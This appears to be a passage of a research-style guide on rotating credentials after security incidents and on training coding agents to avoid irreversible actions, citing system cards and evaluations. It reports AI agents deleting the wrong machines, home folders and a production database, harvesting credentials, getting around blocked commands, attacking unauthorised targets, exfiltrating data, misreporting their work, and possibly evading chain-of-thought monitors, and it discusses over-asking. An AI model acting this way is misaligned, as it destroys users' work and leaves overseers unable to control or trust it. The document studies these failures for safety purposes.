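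The compromise of Trivy, an open-source security scanner, shows the danger of replacing credentials one at a time. According to *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) by Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, attackers stole a privileged token from the project's automation in late February 2026. The team disclosed the incident on 1 March and rotated its credentials. On 19 March, the attackers used credentials that still worked to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of a companion tool to code that stole secrets from users' build systems. The team found the attack about three hours after it began, but on 22 March the attackers returned, published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public.

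Aqua Security says that the March rotation was "not fully comprehensive". NVD's *CVE-2026-33634 Detail* says more specifically that it "was not atomic", meaning that the team didn't revoke all the credentials at the same time. The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in Wiz's *GHSA-69fq-xp46-6x23*, says that the rotation lasted a few days and that the attackers could have used a still-valid token to steal the new secrets. If that happened, which isn't established, some of the replacements were compromised from the start, and a more complete list of credentials wouldn't have helped. Revoking all the old tokens before issuing new ones would probably have helped, although it would have stopped Trivy's releases for a while.

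CircleCI, which builds and tests software for other companies and stores the secrets this requires, mostly avoided the problem. By its own account, its January 2023 incident began when malware on an engineer's laptop stole a sign-on session that had already passed two-factor authentication. The engineer's job included issuing production access tokens, so the thief could get into production systems. On 22 December 2022, the thief copied customers' keys and tokens. These were encrypted, but the thief also took the encryption keys from a running process.

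CircleCI shut off the engineer's access at 16:35 UTC on 4 January, and by 22:30 it had replaced every production machine that might have been exposed. Four hours later it emailed customers about the incident and asked them to replace "any and all secrets" stored with the company. The Pragmatic Engineer's *CircleCI’s unnoticed holiday security breach* reproduces the email. If CircleCI had sent it a day earlier, customers might have put their new secrets on machines that the thief still controlled.

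The exception was customers' GitHub tokens, which CircleCI began replacing on 31 December, before it knew how the thief had got in. Some of the new tokens may therefore have spent more than four days in systems that CircleCI hadn't yet cleaned. CircleCI found no sign of the thief there after 22 December, so this probably did no harm.

### What makes rotation expensive

To replace a secret safely, someone first has to find every program that uses it. A developer's machine can hold many secrets in many places. The best data on this comes from Shai-Hulud 2, a worm that spread through npm packages in November 2025 and published the secrets it found. GitGuardian identified 33,185 unique secrets from 6,943 machines, and at least 3,760 of them still worked when it checked. It estimates that 59% of the machines were build runners, which compile and test code automatically, and the rest were personal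 workstations.

Dividing the two totals gives 4.8 secrets per machine, but this understates the number on a typical machine because a secret found on several machines counts only once. GitGuardian's chart shows more than 10 secrets on 44% of machines, although the text of its full report gives about 30%. The report also says that each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. That may be too high, because GitGuardian's original analysis from November 2025 notes that the worm sometimes used one victim's GitHub token to upload another victim's data, which created extra copies. None of these figures separates workstations from build runners, so they are only a rough guide to what an agent could find on a laptop.

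Rotation also takes staff time, because someone has to change each program's settings, restart it and check that it works. Nobody seems to have published a study of how many staff hours or minutes of downtime a rotation takes. The nearest evidence is how long companies took to replace credentials after a break-in. *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), from the monitoring software company Grafana Labs, includes a detailed timeline. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, gives a less detailed one for Cloudflare, which runs a large network that carries and protects web traffic.

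| Source | What the company or project replaced | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| CircleCI | Customers' tokens for Bitbucket, a code host | 3 hours 35 minutes |
| Grafana Labs | All credentials the attackers could have reached, in a second rotation | About 28 hours |
| Wiz | Trivy's credentials, in the first rotation | A few days |
| CircleCI | Customers' GitHub tokens | 7 days 3.5 hours |
| Prince and colleagues | More than 5,000 production credentials at Cloudflare | Part of a 39-day security project |

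These times don't show how many people did the work, but the difference between CircleCI's two rotations shows how much can depend on outsiders. CircleCI replaced the Bitbucket tokens together with Atlassian, which runs Bitbucket. GitHub's limits on automated requests slowed the replacement of the GitHub tokens, even after CircleCI worked with GitHub to raise them. Working with AWS to warn customers whose AWS credentials might be affected took more than four days. A small company may have to wait for a payment provider or customer to install a new key before it can revoke the old one.

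Downtime and mistakes are harder to predict. A team that misses one service may cause an outage, while a team that misses one credential may let the thief back in. Fear of an outage is GitGuardian's explanation for why so many leaked secrets still work. In January 2026 it retested secrets that had worked when it found them on public GitHub:

| Year found | Share still working in January 2026 |
|---|---|
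| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

The small differences between years suggest that owners who don't replace a leaked secret within months usually never do. Fear of an outage can't be the whole explanation, since some of these secrets must belong to abandoned projects or to people who don't know about the leak. The figures don't show how quickly a company acts once it knows, but even well-publicized leaks don't always get a quick response. After Shai-Hulud 2, more than 60% of the leaked npm tokens still worked when Wiz checked, according to IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman*. Entro's *Banks, Governments, Fortune 500 Tech* found some powerful cloud and build credentials still working more than 72 hours after the attack became public.

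### When rotation is worth the cost

A simple rule is to rotate a credential when

p × L > C,

where p is the chance that someone will misuse it if it stays in place, L is the loss this would cause, and C is the cost of rotating it. Nobody can measure p precisely after an incident, but the owner only needs to judge whether it is above C/L.

Suppose that replacing the example laptop's shared database password takes 12 staff hours at $100 an hour and stops four services for 10 minutes, at $300 a minute. The cost is

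C = 12 × $100 + 10 × $300 = $4,200.

If a thief with the password could cause a loss of $500,000, rotation is worthwhile when the chance of misuse is above $4,200 ÷ $500,000, or 0.84%. These figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on the length of the outage:

| Rotation | Cost | Worthwhile if the chance of misuse is above |
|---|---|---|
| Planned, with no outage | $1,200 | 0.24% |
| Emergency, with a 10-minute outage | $4,200 | 0.84% |
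| Emergency, with a two-hour outage | $37,200 | 7.44% |

The 10-minute outage estimate applies if the team knows which services use the password and can update them all at once. If the team has to discover them one by one as they fail, two hours is more realistic.

The same figures help to choose between a planned and an emergency rotation. The 10-minute outage adds $3,000, so revoking first makes sense if the chance of misuse during the overlap is above 0.6% ($3,000 ÷ $500,000). The chance is easily above that if a thief is known to have the password, but probably not if the model provider has a copy for the day or two that a planned rotation takes.

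The rule treats a 1% chance of losing $500,000 as no worse than a certain loss of $5,000. A small company might not survive the larger loss, so it should rotate at a lower probability than the rule sets. The rule also assumes that rotation works. If a thief still has a parent credential and can use it to read the new password, the company has spent $4,200 and gained almost no protection.

The table ranks all eight credentials for a developer who has only the transcript and has to treat every credential as exposed. It assumes that the SSH key opens the servers that run the four services.

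| Order | Credential | Reason for its place | L | C | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cloud sign-on session | Issues role credentials | $500,000 | $100 | 0.02% |
| 2 | Static cloud key | Can issue temporary credentials | $500,000 | $400 | 0.08% |
| 3 | GitHub token | Can change workflows that use other secrets | $300,000 | $100 | 0.03% |
| 4 | SSH key | Opens the servers that will hold the new database password | $200,000 | $200 | 0.10% |
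| 5 | Browser cookies | Email access can be used to reset other passwords | $200,000 | $50 | 0.03% |
| 6 | Database password | Opens live customer data | $500,000 | $4,200 | 0.84% |
| 7 | Payment key | The agent is known to have read it | $100,000 | $800 | 0.80% |
| 8 | Package-publishing token | The agent may never have read it | $200,000 | $100 | 0.05% |

The developer should revoke all of the first five credentials before creating a new database password, because each could help a thief obtain the new password. They come first even though the database password protects the most sensitive data. Revoking the five takes only minutes, and most of the work is setting up their replacements, which can wait.

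Suppose the developer estimates a 2% chance of misuse for each of the four credentials the agent is known to have read, because nothing rules out an upload. That is above all four thresholds, so it is worth revoking them immediately. If full records showed that the values went only to the model provider, the estimate might fall to 0.5%. An emergency rotation of the database password or payment key would then cost more than it is worth, but a planned one would still be worthwhile. A planned rotation of the payment key would cost about $200 and be worthwhile if the chance of misuse were above 0.2%.

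### Replacing everything or only what the agent read

Leaving the GitHub token, SSH key, publishing token and browser cookies unrotated is risky because the file-read records may be wrong or someone may misinterpret them. Cloudflare and Grafana Labs both made this kind of mistake.

On 18 October 2023, an intruder who had broken into Okta, a sign-on provider, obtained a set of Cloudflare's credentials. That month, Cloudflare wrote that it had identified the "complete scope of compromise" and contained the incident. According to Prince and colleagues, Cloudflare meant to replace all of the credentials, which numbered in the thousands, but left out one token and three service accounts because it wrongly believed they were unused. Those four were at most about 0.2% of the total, but the intruder began trying them on 14 November and soon got into Cloudflare's internal wiki, bug database and source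 code. The intruder also created an ordinary-looking user account in case Cloudflare removed the service account already in use. They read tickets about rotating secrets and about the company's response to the Okta break-in.

After removing the intruder on 24 November, Cloudflare replaced every production credential, more than 5,000 in all, and examined 4,893 systems. It reinstalled every machine in its global network and replaced equipment at a data center in Brazil that the intruder had tried and failed to enter. The most urgent work ended on 5 January. An outside investigation found no activity that Cloudflare had missed, so much of this work may have been unnecessary, but Cloudflare couldn't have known that in November.

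Cloudflare's first mistake is easy to avoid. Revoking a credential that nobody uses disrupts almost nothing, so C is close to zero and even a tiny chance of misuse justifies revoking it. If the credential turns out to be in use, a program will fail and the owner will learn who was using it.

Grafana Labs decided which credentials to rotate by analyzing what attackers had reached. On 11 May 2026, the malicious TanStack packages ran on its build machines and stole credentials. The company replaced a large number of tokens the same day and believed it had found them all. Grafana Labs (2026) says it later found that a workflow it had "originally deemed not impacted" was compromised. Sixty hours after the theft, attackers used the one credential it had missed. They copied all of its repositories and demanded a ransom, which the company refused to pay.

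For the second rotation, about three and a half hours after declaring an incident, Grafana Labs suspended all its GitHub applications, not just those known to be affected. It then replaced or suspended every credential the attackers could have reached. Afterwards, it froze all non-critical code changes and deployments for more than eight days while staff reviewed the code. They carried out 1,500 security reviews of code changes, audited 280 GitHub applications and scanned 1,200 repositories. This probably took far more time and effort than replacing one extra token on 11 May would have.

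These cases are a strong argument for replacing everything an intruder could have reached. They are a weaker one for replacing everything after ordinary overreach by an agent, because Cloudflare and Grafana Labs both knew that a thief had their credentials. For the four credentials on the example laptop that the agent apparently didn't read, the total cost of replacement is $450 and the combined possible loss is $900,000. The decision depends on the chance that the records are wrong and on the chance of misuse if they are:

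| Situation | Chance of misuse if the agent did read them | Replace all four if the chance that the records are wrong is above |
|---|---|---|
| Overreach, with no sign of an attacker | 0.5% | 10% |
| Cause unknown, with an unexplained connection | 2% | 2.5% |
| Known attack | 20% | 0.25% |

With good records and no attacker, leaving the four secrets in place is reasonable. After a known attack, only almost perfect records would justify not replacing them to save $450. If the developer has no file-read records, the chance that the agent read at least one of the four is probably well above 10%, so replacing them is worthwhile even without an attacker.

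The decision is harder for a large company because the more credentials it replaces, the more likely it is to miss one. If a team has a 0.1% chance of missing each credential, the chance of missing at least one is about 0.8% for eight credentials and about 86% for 2,000. A company that replaces all its credentials therefore needs a way to check for any it missed. CircleCI revoked all personal access tokens created before a set time, a method that doesn't depend on a list of tokens. A company can revoke credentials this way only if it issues them itself.

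The number of reported intrusions doesn't show whether a broad rotation was worthwhile. When CircleCI published its report, fewer than five customers had told it of unauthorized access to their other systems, which CircleCI couldn't see itself. The low number could mean that the thief did little with the stolen secrets, or that customers replaced them in time.

### Lowering the cost beforehand

A company can make rotation much easier by preparing before an incident, starting with a list of each credential's owner, the programs that use it, and how to revoke it. The list shouldn't contain the secrets, and someone should keep a copy off the laptop. CircleCI had to give its customers a script that listed their stored secrets, and it added a field to its service so they could check when each one had last changed. Customers who already had such a list could start replacing secrets immediately.

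Rehearsing a rotation tests whether the list of everything that uses a secret is complete. On the example laptop, the developer could create a second database account, move the four services to it and then disable the first account for an hour during a quiet period. Anything that fails still depends on the first account and is missing from the list, and re-enabling the account fixes it. The next rehearsal would move the services back to the first account.

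Automation makes the biggest difference to C. If the four services fetch the password from a central store when they connect, the developer only has to change it in the database and the store. HashiCorp notes that this works without interruption only for programs that don't keep their own copy of the secret, so a rehearsal should include restarting any that do. Suppose this reduces an emergency rotation to one staff hour with no outage:

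| | Unprepared | Prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | $1,200 | $100 |
| Outage | $3,000 | None |
| Worthwhile if the chance of misuse is above | 0.84% | 0.02% |

Two rehearsals a year cost $800 if each takes four staff hours. They make each emergency rotation $4,100 cheaper, so they pay for themselves if the company has an emergency rotation about once every five years. This estimate excludes the mistakes that rehearsals prevent and the initial work of connecting the services to the store. At $100 per rotation, the developer can replace the password after any session in which the agent reads it, without first finding out where the copy went.

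Automation also creates a new parent credential. A program that changes database passwords needs administrator rights on the database, and anyone who controls the program can obtain every new password it creates. Like a credential broker, this program and the central store must be inaccessible to the agent.

Both CircleCI and Grafana Labs changed their systems to make the next rotation smaller. CircleCI planned to replace customers' GitHub tokens automatically at regular intervals. Grafana Labs moved its repositories to a broker that issues short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens, and kept each repository under the code freeze until that repository had switched. A token that expires within the hour rarely needs rotation, so the company can concentrate on the few remaining static secrets, such as the example laptop's payment key.

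## Training models to avoid irreversible actions

The measures described so far work from outside the model, by limiting what it can reach or saving what it might destroy. Developers can also train the model to prefer reversible actions. Researchers worked on this for simulated robots and small puzzle worlds years before agents ran shell commands. AI companies now train coding agents on a much narrower version of this, mostly to leave the user's work alone.

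### Early methods

The early methods use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high one. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained simulated robots in two skills at once. One policy (a rule for choosing actions) learned the task, and a second learned to bring the robot back to where it started. Before each action a in state s, the system checked an estimate of how well the second policy could return from there:

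if Q_reset(s, a) < Q_min, the reset policy takes over.

The robots needed far fewer manual resets. But the estimate comes from experience, so it is least reliable in unfamiliar situations. The researchers trained several estimates and compared them to reduce this problem.

Returning to the start is a crude goal, because most useful work is supposed to change something. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, instead penalize the agent for losing options:

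penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b, s) − R(x, s), 0)

x is the state the agent has produced, b is a baseline such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing, and the sum runs over all N possible states s. R(x, s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s. In a predictable world, R(x, s) is γ^k, where k is the smallest number of steps from x to s and γ is slightly below 1, or zero if the agent cannot reach s from x. The agent maximizes its task reward minus β times the penalty, where β sets how much lost options matter.

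Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced in 2019, replaces states with goals. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, and the penalty is the total change in how well the agent could pursue them:

penalty = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing)|

Attainable utility preservation penalizes an agent for changes in its ability to achieve auxiliary goals, whether gains or losses. It divides the penalty by a scale factor to keep it comparable across tasks. The method produced cautious behavior even when the auxiliary goals were randomly generated. It also penalizes an agent for giving itself administrator rights, which relative reachability does not do because the agent loses no options.

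Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, found a way to learn reversibility without labels. They trained a classifier to predict which of two observations came first. If it is nearly always right, the earlier observation rarely follows the later one, and the agent avoids the action that leads from the earlier to the later. On a workstation, this method would classify changes that are rarely undone as irreversible, even when they are easy to undo. For example, version numbers in a project nearly always rise, but anyone can reinstall an older version.

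### Freeing disk space

To see how such a penalty works, suppose an agent has to free space on a full drive. It can either delete some old files or move them to a trash folder on a second drive. (Trash is usually on the same drive, where it frees no space until someone empties it.)

The files can be in place, in the trash or deleted. In one step, the agent can move them in or out of the trash or delete them from either place, but it can't restore deleted files. With γ = 0.9 and doing nothing as the baseline, moving the files to the trash makes only one state harder to reach, since putting them back takes a step, so the penalty is (1 − 0.9) ÷ 3, or 0.033. Deleting them makes two states impossible to reach, so the penalty is (1 + 0.9) ÷ 3, or 0.633.

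If both routes earn the same task reward, the agent will use the trash for any positive β. If the trash is slower and earns 0.9 instead of 1, the agent will use it when β is above 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.17.

Now suppose the agent sends an outsider a copy of the files. The penalty is zero because the originals are still in place. The designer can fix this by recording whether an outsider has a copy, which doubles the number of states to six. The agent can share the files in one step while they still exist, but nothing can undo the sharing.

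| Action | Penalty if the state records only the files | Penalty if it also records who has a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Move the files to the trash | 0.033 | 0.032 |
| Delete the files | 0.633 | 0.737 |
| Send a copy to an outsider | 0 | 0.467 |

The formula now counts the disclosure, but it also has the unwanted effect of raising the penalty for deletion. An agent that has deleted the files can no longer disclose them, and the formula treats that as another lost option.

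A real computer has too many states to average over, and nobody can record what every recipient knows. A trainer could approximate the second column by logging what leaves the machine, much as the session guard described earlier does. No company is known to train its coding agents on the full formula, and companies instead reward particular behaviors.

### OpenAI's training on conflicting edits

OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during a task. An agent that sees an unexpected change may mistake it for its own error and revert it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes how the company addressed this during reinforcement learning. A second model played the user and made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and the agent was rewarded if it did not revert them.

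OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training, along with new prompts in Codex's command-line program that instruct the model to resolve conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

OpenAI measures the result with a test of destructive action avoidance, in which the model has to preserve the user's changes and avoid destroying data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) adds a harder test, in which the agent has to undo its own changes after a long session, in a workspace that also contains the user's changes. "Perfect reversion" means that the agent removes its own work and leaves the user's alone, while "user work preserved" means only that the user's work is left alone. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

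| Model | Destructive action avoidance | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

Avoidance scores rise steadily in the first column, but GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 12 points higher than its predecessor on avoidance, did worse on both cleanup measures. It had learned not to overwrite the work of a user editing alongside it, but this didn't help when the task itself was to delete things. OpenAI then trained its agents to revert their own changes while protecting simulated user work, and perfect reversion reached 0.52. These results suggest that the training improved the behavior it covered and little else, although the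 models differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training.

Even GPT-5.5 failed to preserve the user's work in 43% of these deliberately difficult runs. When OpenAI replayed real tasks from its own staff with GPT-5.5, the model acted as though existing work was its own more often than GPT-5.4 had. The cleanup training was meant to remove this confusion. Nearly all the misbehavior in the replay was of low severity, however.

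### GPT-5.6 and the deleted home folders

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 as a family of three models, the largest of which is Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports an avoidance score of 0.83 for Sol, against 0.88 for GPT-5.5 in the same comparison. The smaller models, Terra and Luna, scored 0.81 and 0.73. OpenAI tested and released earlier models with extra cautionary prompts, but trained GPT-5.6 to do without them. The drop from GPT-5.5 may therefore come from removing the prompts, and some of the earlier rise, including GPT-5.3-Codex's jump, may have come from adding them.

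The same card has a stricter measure, which requires the model to complete a difficult task correctly without overwriting anything it shouldn't. Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44. If the two measures cover the same runs, GPT-5.5 completed the task correctly in only half of the runs in which it avoided damage. An agent that does nothing would score perfectly on avoidance, so the combined measure is a better indicator of a model's usefulness.

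OpenAI also replayed internal coding tasks with Sol. It stopped each task at a fixed point, had the model write the next turn with simulated tool results, and used a monitor to rate the outcome from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behavior that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting cloud data without asking. Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase in actual use by its staff, though the rates remained low. OpenAI suspects that the increase is partly due to Sol's greater persistence, especially at the highest reasoning settings.

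In one case, a user told Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in the monitor's summary. Sol couldn't find those names, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped what was running on them and force-removed their working folders. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost.

Users soon reported losses of their own. Hyrax (2026) describes how Bruno Lemos, a developer at the software company Unlayer, had his entire production database cleared, after which Sol wrote that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Others lost files from their home folders. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained that when a user had granted full access, the model sometimes tried to change HOME, the environment variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, to point to a temporary folder. It then deleted the real home folder by mistake,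 presumably because the change hadn't taken effect in the shell that ran the cleanup.

If this explanation is right, training on conflicting edits would hardly have helped, because the agent mistook the user's work for its own temporary files rather than disregarding it. A habit of moving folders to the trash would have helped, because that works even when the agent misidentifies what it is deleting. Codex's default sandbox would also have stopped the deletion.

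### GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI was hardening its training systems after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It says it paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of the training for its next model, GPT-6 Astra, to improve isolation and monitoring and strengthen alignment training. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says OpenAI's training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions wherever they arise, and also uses examples of common sense in agents' environments. This objective is broader than training a model not to revert edits.

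The Astra card's main figures on destructive actions come from a different test, so they aren't a continuation of the series above. In this test, the model works in simulated email, messaging, browsing, project management and sales applications. Instructions are ambiguous and resources look alike, but every task can be done safely. OpenAI ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, meaning instructions for when the model should stop and ask.

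| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Astra took no destructive actions in this test, and neither did Sol once it had the policy, so here a paragraph of instructions worked as well as a new generation of training. Without the policy, Astra exfiltrated data (sent it where it shouldn't go) about two thirds less often than Sol, and adding the policy made no further difference to Astra. Most of the remaining harm is the kind that restoring a snapshot can't repair.

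A replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks gave a similar result. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, compared with 73 for Sol, but more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. In one flagged run, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service, which changed nothing that anyone would need to restore.

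Low figures for Astra are also somewhat suspect, because the monitor relies on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. METR (2026), which had examined Sol, warned in June that a large drop in observed misbehavior might mean that models had learned to evade detection. A deleted folder is visible without the reasoning, so this problem matters less for plainly destructive actions than for credentials, where a harmless read and a harmful one can look identical.

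Recovery also depends on whether an agent admits to damage it caused. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, has a section on "blocker deception". In coding tasks chosen to tempt models into false reports, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra.

### Anthropic's approach

Anthropic puts more weight on stated reasons. Its constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should act and why, lists the reversibility of a harm among the factors Claude should weigh. On long autonomous tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to keep working where it can, for example by making its choices clear and easy to reverse. Anthropic asks for special caution before potentially destructive actions, because pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay then.

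This is close to the approval rule described earlier, except that the model applies it by judgment. A principle can cover a case that no trainer simulated, such as a misdirected HOME variable, but it is hard to score.

Anthropic also measures behavior, and AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes that card's section on destructive actions in production. AISTR also raises the possibility that a more capable model could improve on average while its remaining failures become more severe, because people trust it with more. Losses can therefore rise even as destructive actions become less frequent. If an agent destroys data half as often but has access to systems worth four times as much, the expected loss doubles.

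### The case for an explicit objective

Neither company appears to reward reversibility as such, meaning the choice of an undoable route over a permanent one when both would do the job. The argument that they should has five premises:

1. Agents will keep making mistakes.
2. A mistake does less damage if someone can undo it.
3. A trainer can check in a sandbox whether someone can undo an action.
4. The check doesn't require judging what anyone intended.
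5. A model that learns the habit in training will keep it elsewhere.

There is very strong evidence that models will keep making mistakes. Sol deleted home folders even after several generations of training against data destruction, and Jha and colleagues found that some unsafe behaviors became more common as OpenAI's models grew more capable.

That undoable mistakes do less damage is true of changed files and databases, but only partly true of outages and not true of disclosure.

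The sandbox check is practical for local changes. The trainer saves the state of a container, lets the agent finish its task, and then runs a recovery program that has only the copies and permissions a real owner would have. The more the program fails to restore, the more a grader reduces the reward. The trainer also has to simulate a user who keeps working in the meantime, so that the grader can detect a restore that erases later work. OpenAI's training already includes such a user.

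For actions with outside effects, such as emails and payments, the sandbox can only simulate the service, and the grader has to use someone's label for each action. Those labels are weak, as Sufi found when he reviewed his own team's drafts.

The fourth premise is partly right. A grader can measure what the owner lost by comparing files, so it doesn't have to interpret the user's words, as Claude Code's automatic reviewer does. But to decide whether to penalize the loss, the grader has to know what the user intended. For example, if the user asked the agent to erase a customer's records permanently, a recoverable deletion is a failure.

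The fifth premise is the least certain, and the evidence on it comes after the objections.

### Objections and replies

Penalizing irreversible actions can make an agent refuse or ask too often. Doing nothing is perfectly reversible, so a simple penalty rewards stalling. POLAR had this problem in its retail tests. One of OpenAI's tests for GPT-5.6 checks whether agents ask for confirmation to avoid a task they could simply do. Extra questions also reduce safety, because people refuse fewer dangerous commands after many approval prompts.

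The reply is to penalize only avoidable losses:

reward = task success − β × (options lost − fewest options lost by any successful route)

Trainers usually let a model attempt each task several times, so they can take the second figure from the most careful attempt that succeeded. In the disk example, the penalty for deleting the files would be (0.633 − 0.033) × β, or 0.6β. If the user had asked for permanent deletion, deletion would be the only way to succeed and would carry no penalty. An agent that stalls would earn no task reward. This answers most of the objection if the model finds the careful route in at least one attempt.

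**The agent will interfere with other people to prevent irreversible changes.** In one of Krakovna and colleagues' puzzle worlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a person who is about to eat it. An agent with a penalty for any departure from the starting state takes the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi can't be undone. A coding agent with the same penalty might stop a colleague from deleting an old branch.

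Krakovna and colleagues propose comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. If a colleague is going to delete a branch anyway, the agent gains nothing by interfering. A sandbox can run both versions from one snapshot, but it has to run them long enough to show delayed effects. If the agent schedules a job to delete files at midnight, the files are still there a minute later, and by the agent's next step the deletion is already part of what would happen if it did nothing. Running both versions past midnight will reveal the deletion.

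**The agent will hoard copies.** An agent that must always be able to undo its changes has a reason to copy everything first. On the example laptop, copying the .env file before an edit would create a second file that could leak the database password and payment key, and the developer would have to find that copy after an incident. The disk example shows that the penalty can even discourage an agent from deleting a stray password, since deletion removes options. Sol has already done something similar for other reasons. When a remote job couldn't read its cloud files, Sol searched hidden credential caches on one machine and copied an access-token file and two cache files to another. Anyone can delete those copies, so a measure based on files would rate this as almost perfectly reversible.

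It is best to have the harness or file system make backups instead of the agent. Either one can save earlier states where the agent can't read them, then delete them after a set time. The trainer can give the agent no credit for copies it makes itself, and should count new copies of credential files as disclosures. This works well where snapshots exist, but on a remote service the agent may have to make its own copy.

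If a snapshot can always undo most of the damage from mistakes in training, a model may learn to be careless and remain so on a laptop with no snapshots. An undo feature that recovers 80% of the loss from each mistake reduces the total loss only if the agent makes fewer than five times as many mistakes as it would without undo. OpenAI raises a related concern in the Astra card, that a model may act carelessly because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment.

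Agents may take more risks when they know that undo is available. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, so it is hard to say how much it matters. A trainer can counter it by making undo fail in some runs, without telling the model which, and by penalizing every restore. The agents at Hugging Face ran their destructive cloud requests as dry runs, which at least shows that a model can preview an action when it has reason to.

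**The agent will ignore disclosure.** This objection is correct, and no choice of β fixes it. Astra's figures show no destructive actions but data exfiltration in more than 4% of tests. Disclosure needs its own objective, based on what leaves the machine and what the agent read beforehand. Training only for reversibility could even make disclosure worse, because an agent that has learned that reading and copying carry no penalty will do more of both. A trainer should therefore add both objectives or neither.

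### Whether the training carries over

A workstation's files, tools and user habits differ from those in any training sandbox, so training a model to avoid irreversible actions helps little if it learns to do so only on familiar tasks. OpenAI's best evidence that this behavior can carry over to unfamiliar tasks comes from tests the company built after Astra finished training, or without training Astra on anything similar.

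In one test, a second model has just blocked a command as unsafe. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In another, the model encounters an access error or a policy warning. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. In a third, the model is given very hard hacking problems alongside an easier target that it has no permission to attack. Sol attacked the easier target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. All three tests used the highest reasoning setting, without OpenAI's outside safeguards. Astra improved on Sol in all three, but 19% is still high for an agent with access to someone's credentials.

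The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found more failures when it gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules explicitly prohibited using it, this fell to 2 of 500. Astra considered what it was allowed to do in every run that the institute checked for this, and often went ahead anyway. It may have believed, correctly, that the targets were simulated, so the result is weaker evidence about how it would treat real systems.

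Apollo Research also tested Astra and found that the model showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior under those conditions provide little evidence about the model either way.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which the institute published in October 2026, reports a similar gap between judgment and action in Claude Mythos 5. The institute replayed a test in which the model had planted malicious code in a real software project. Telling the model that the target was a real, uninvolved person didn't make it attack less often, yet when the institute asked about the same action separately, the model often called it harmful. Training a model to label commands as reversible or irreversible could therefore produce excellent labels without changing what the model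 does, so the reward has to depend on its actions.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026), a paper from Anthropic, compared kinds of alignment training on older Claude models. Training a model on cases resembling the test improved its test score, but separate audits found no such gain. Training it to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, a quite different activity, reduced its own misbehavior on the test almost to zero. Documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. The equivalent for irreversible actions would be to train a model to help people plan changes they can undo, and to explain why, in addition to rewarding it for leaving a simulated user's edits alone. This might carry over better than the reward alone, but nobody has shown that it works for file deletions.

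Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The May result still shows that some training can transfer on one test, but Lindsey's statement makes it unwise to assume that training will transfer. OpenAI's cleanup scores for GPT-5.3-Codex look like an example of the same poor generalization.

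Long sessions may also weaken the effect. OpenAI tested its always-on agents, called dots, which run on Astra, on a series of tasks that each had different limits. The agents moderately overstepped their limits in 8.6% of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. None of these cases was severe. Most tests of destructive actions cover a single task, but people often leave a coding agent running all day.

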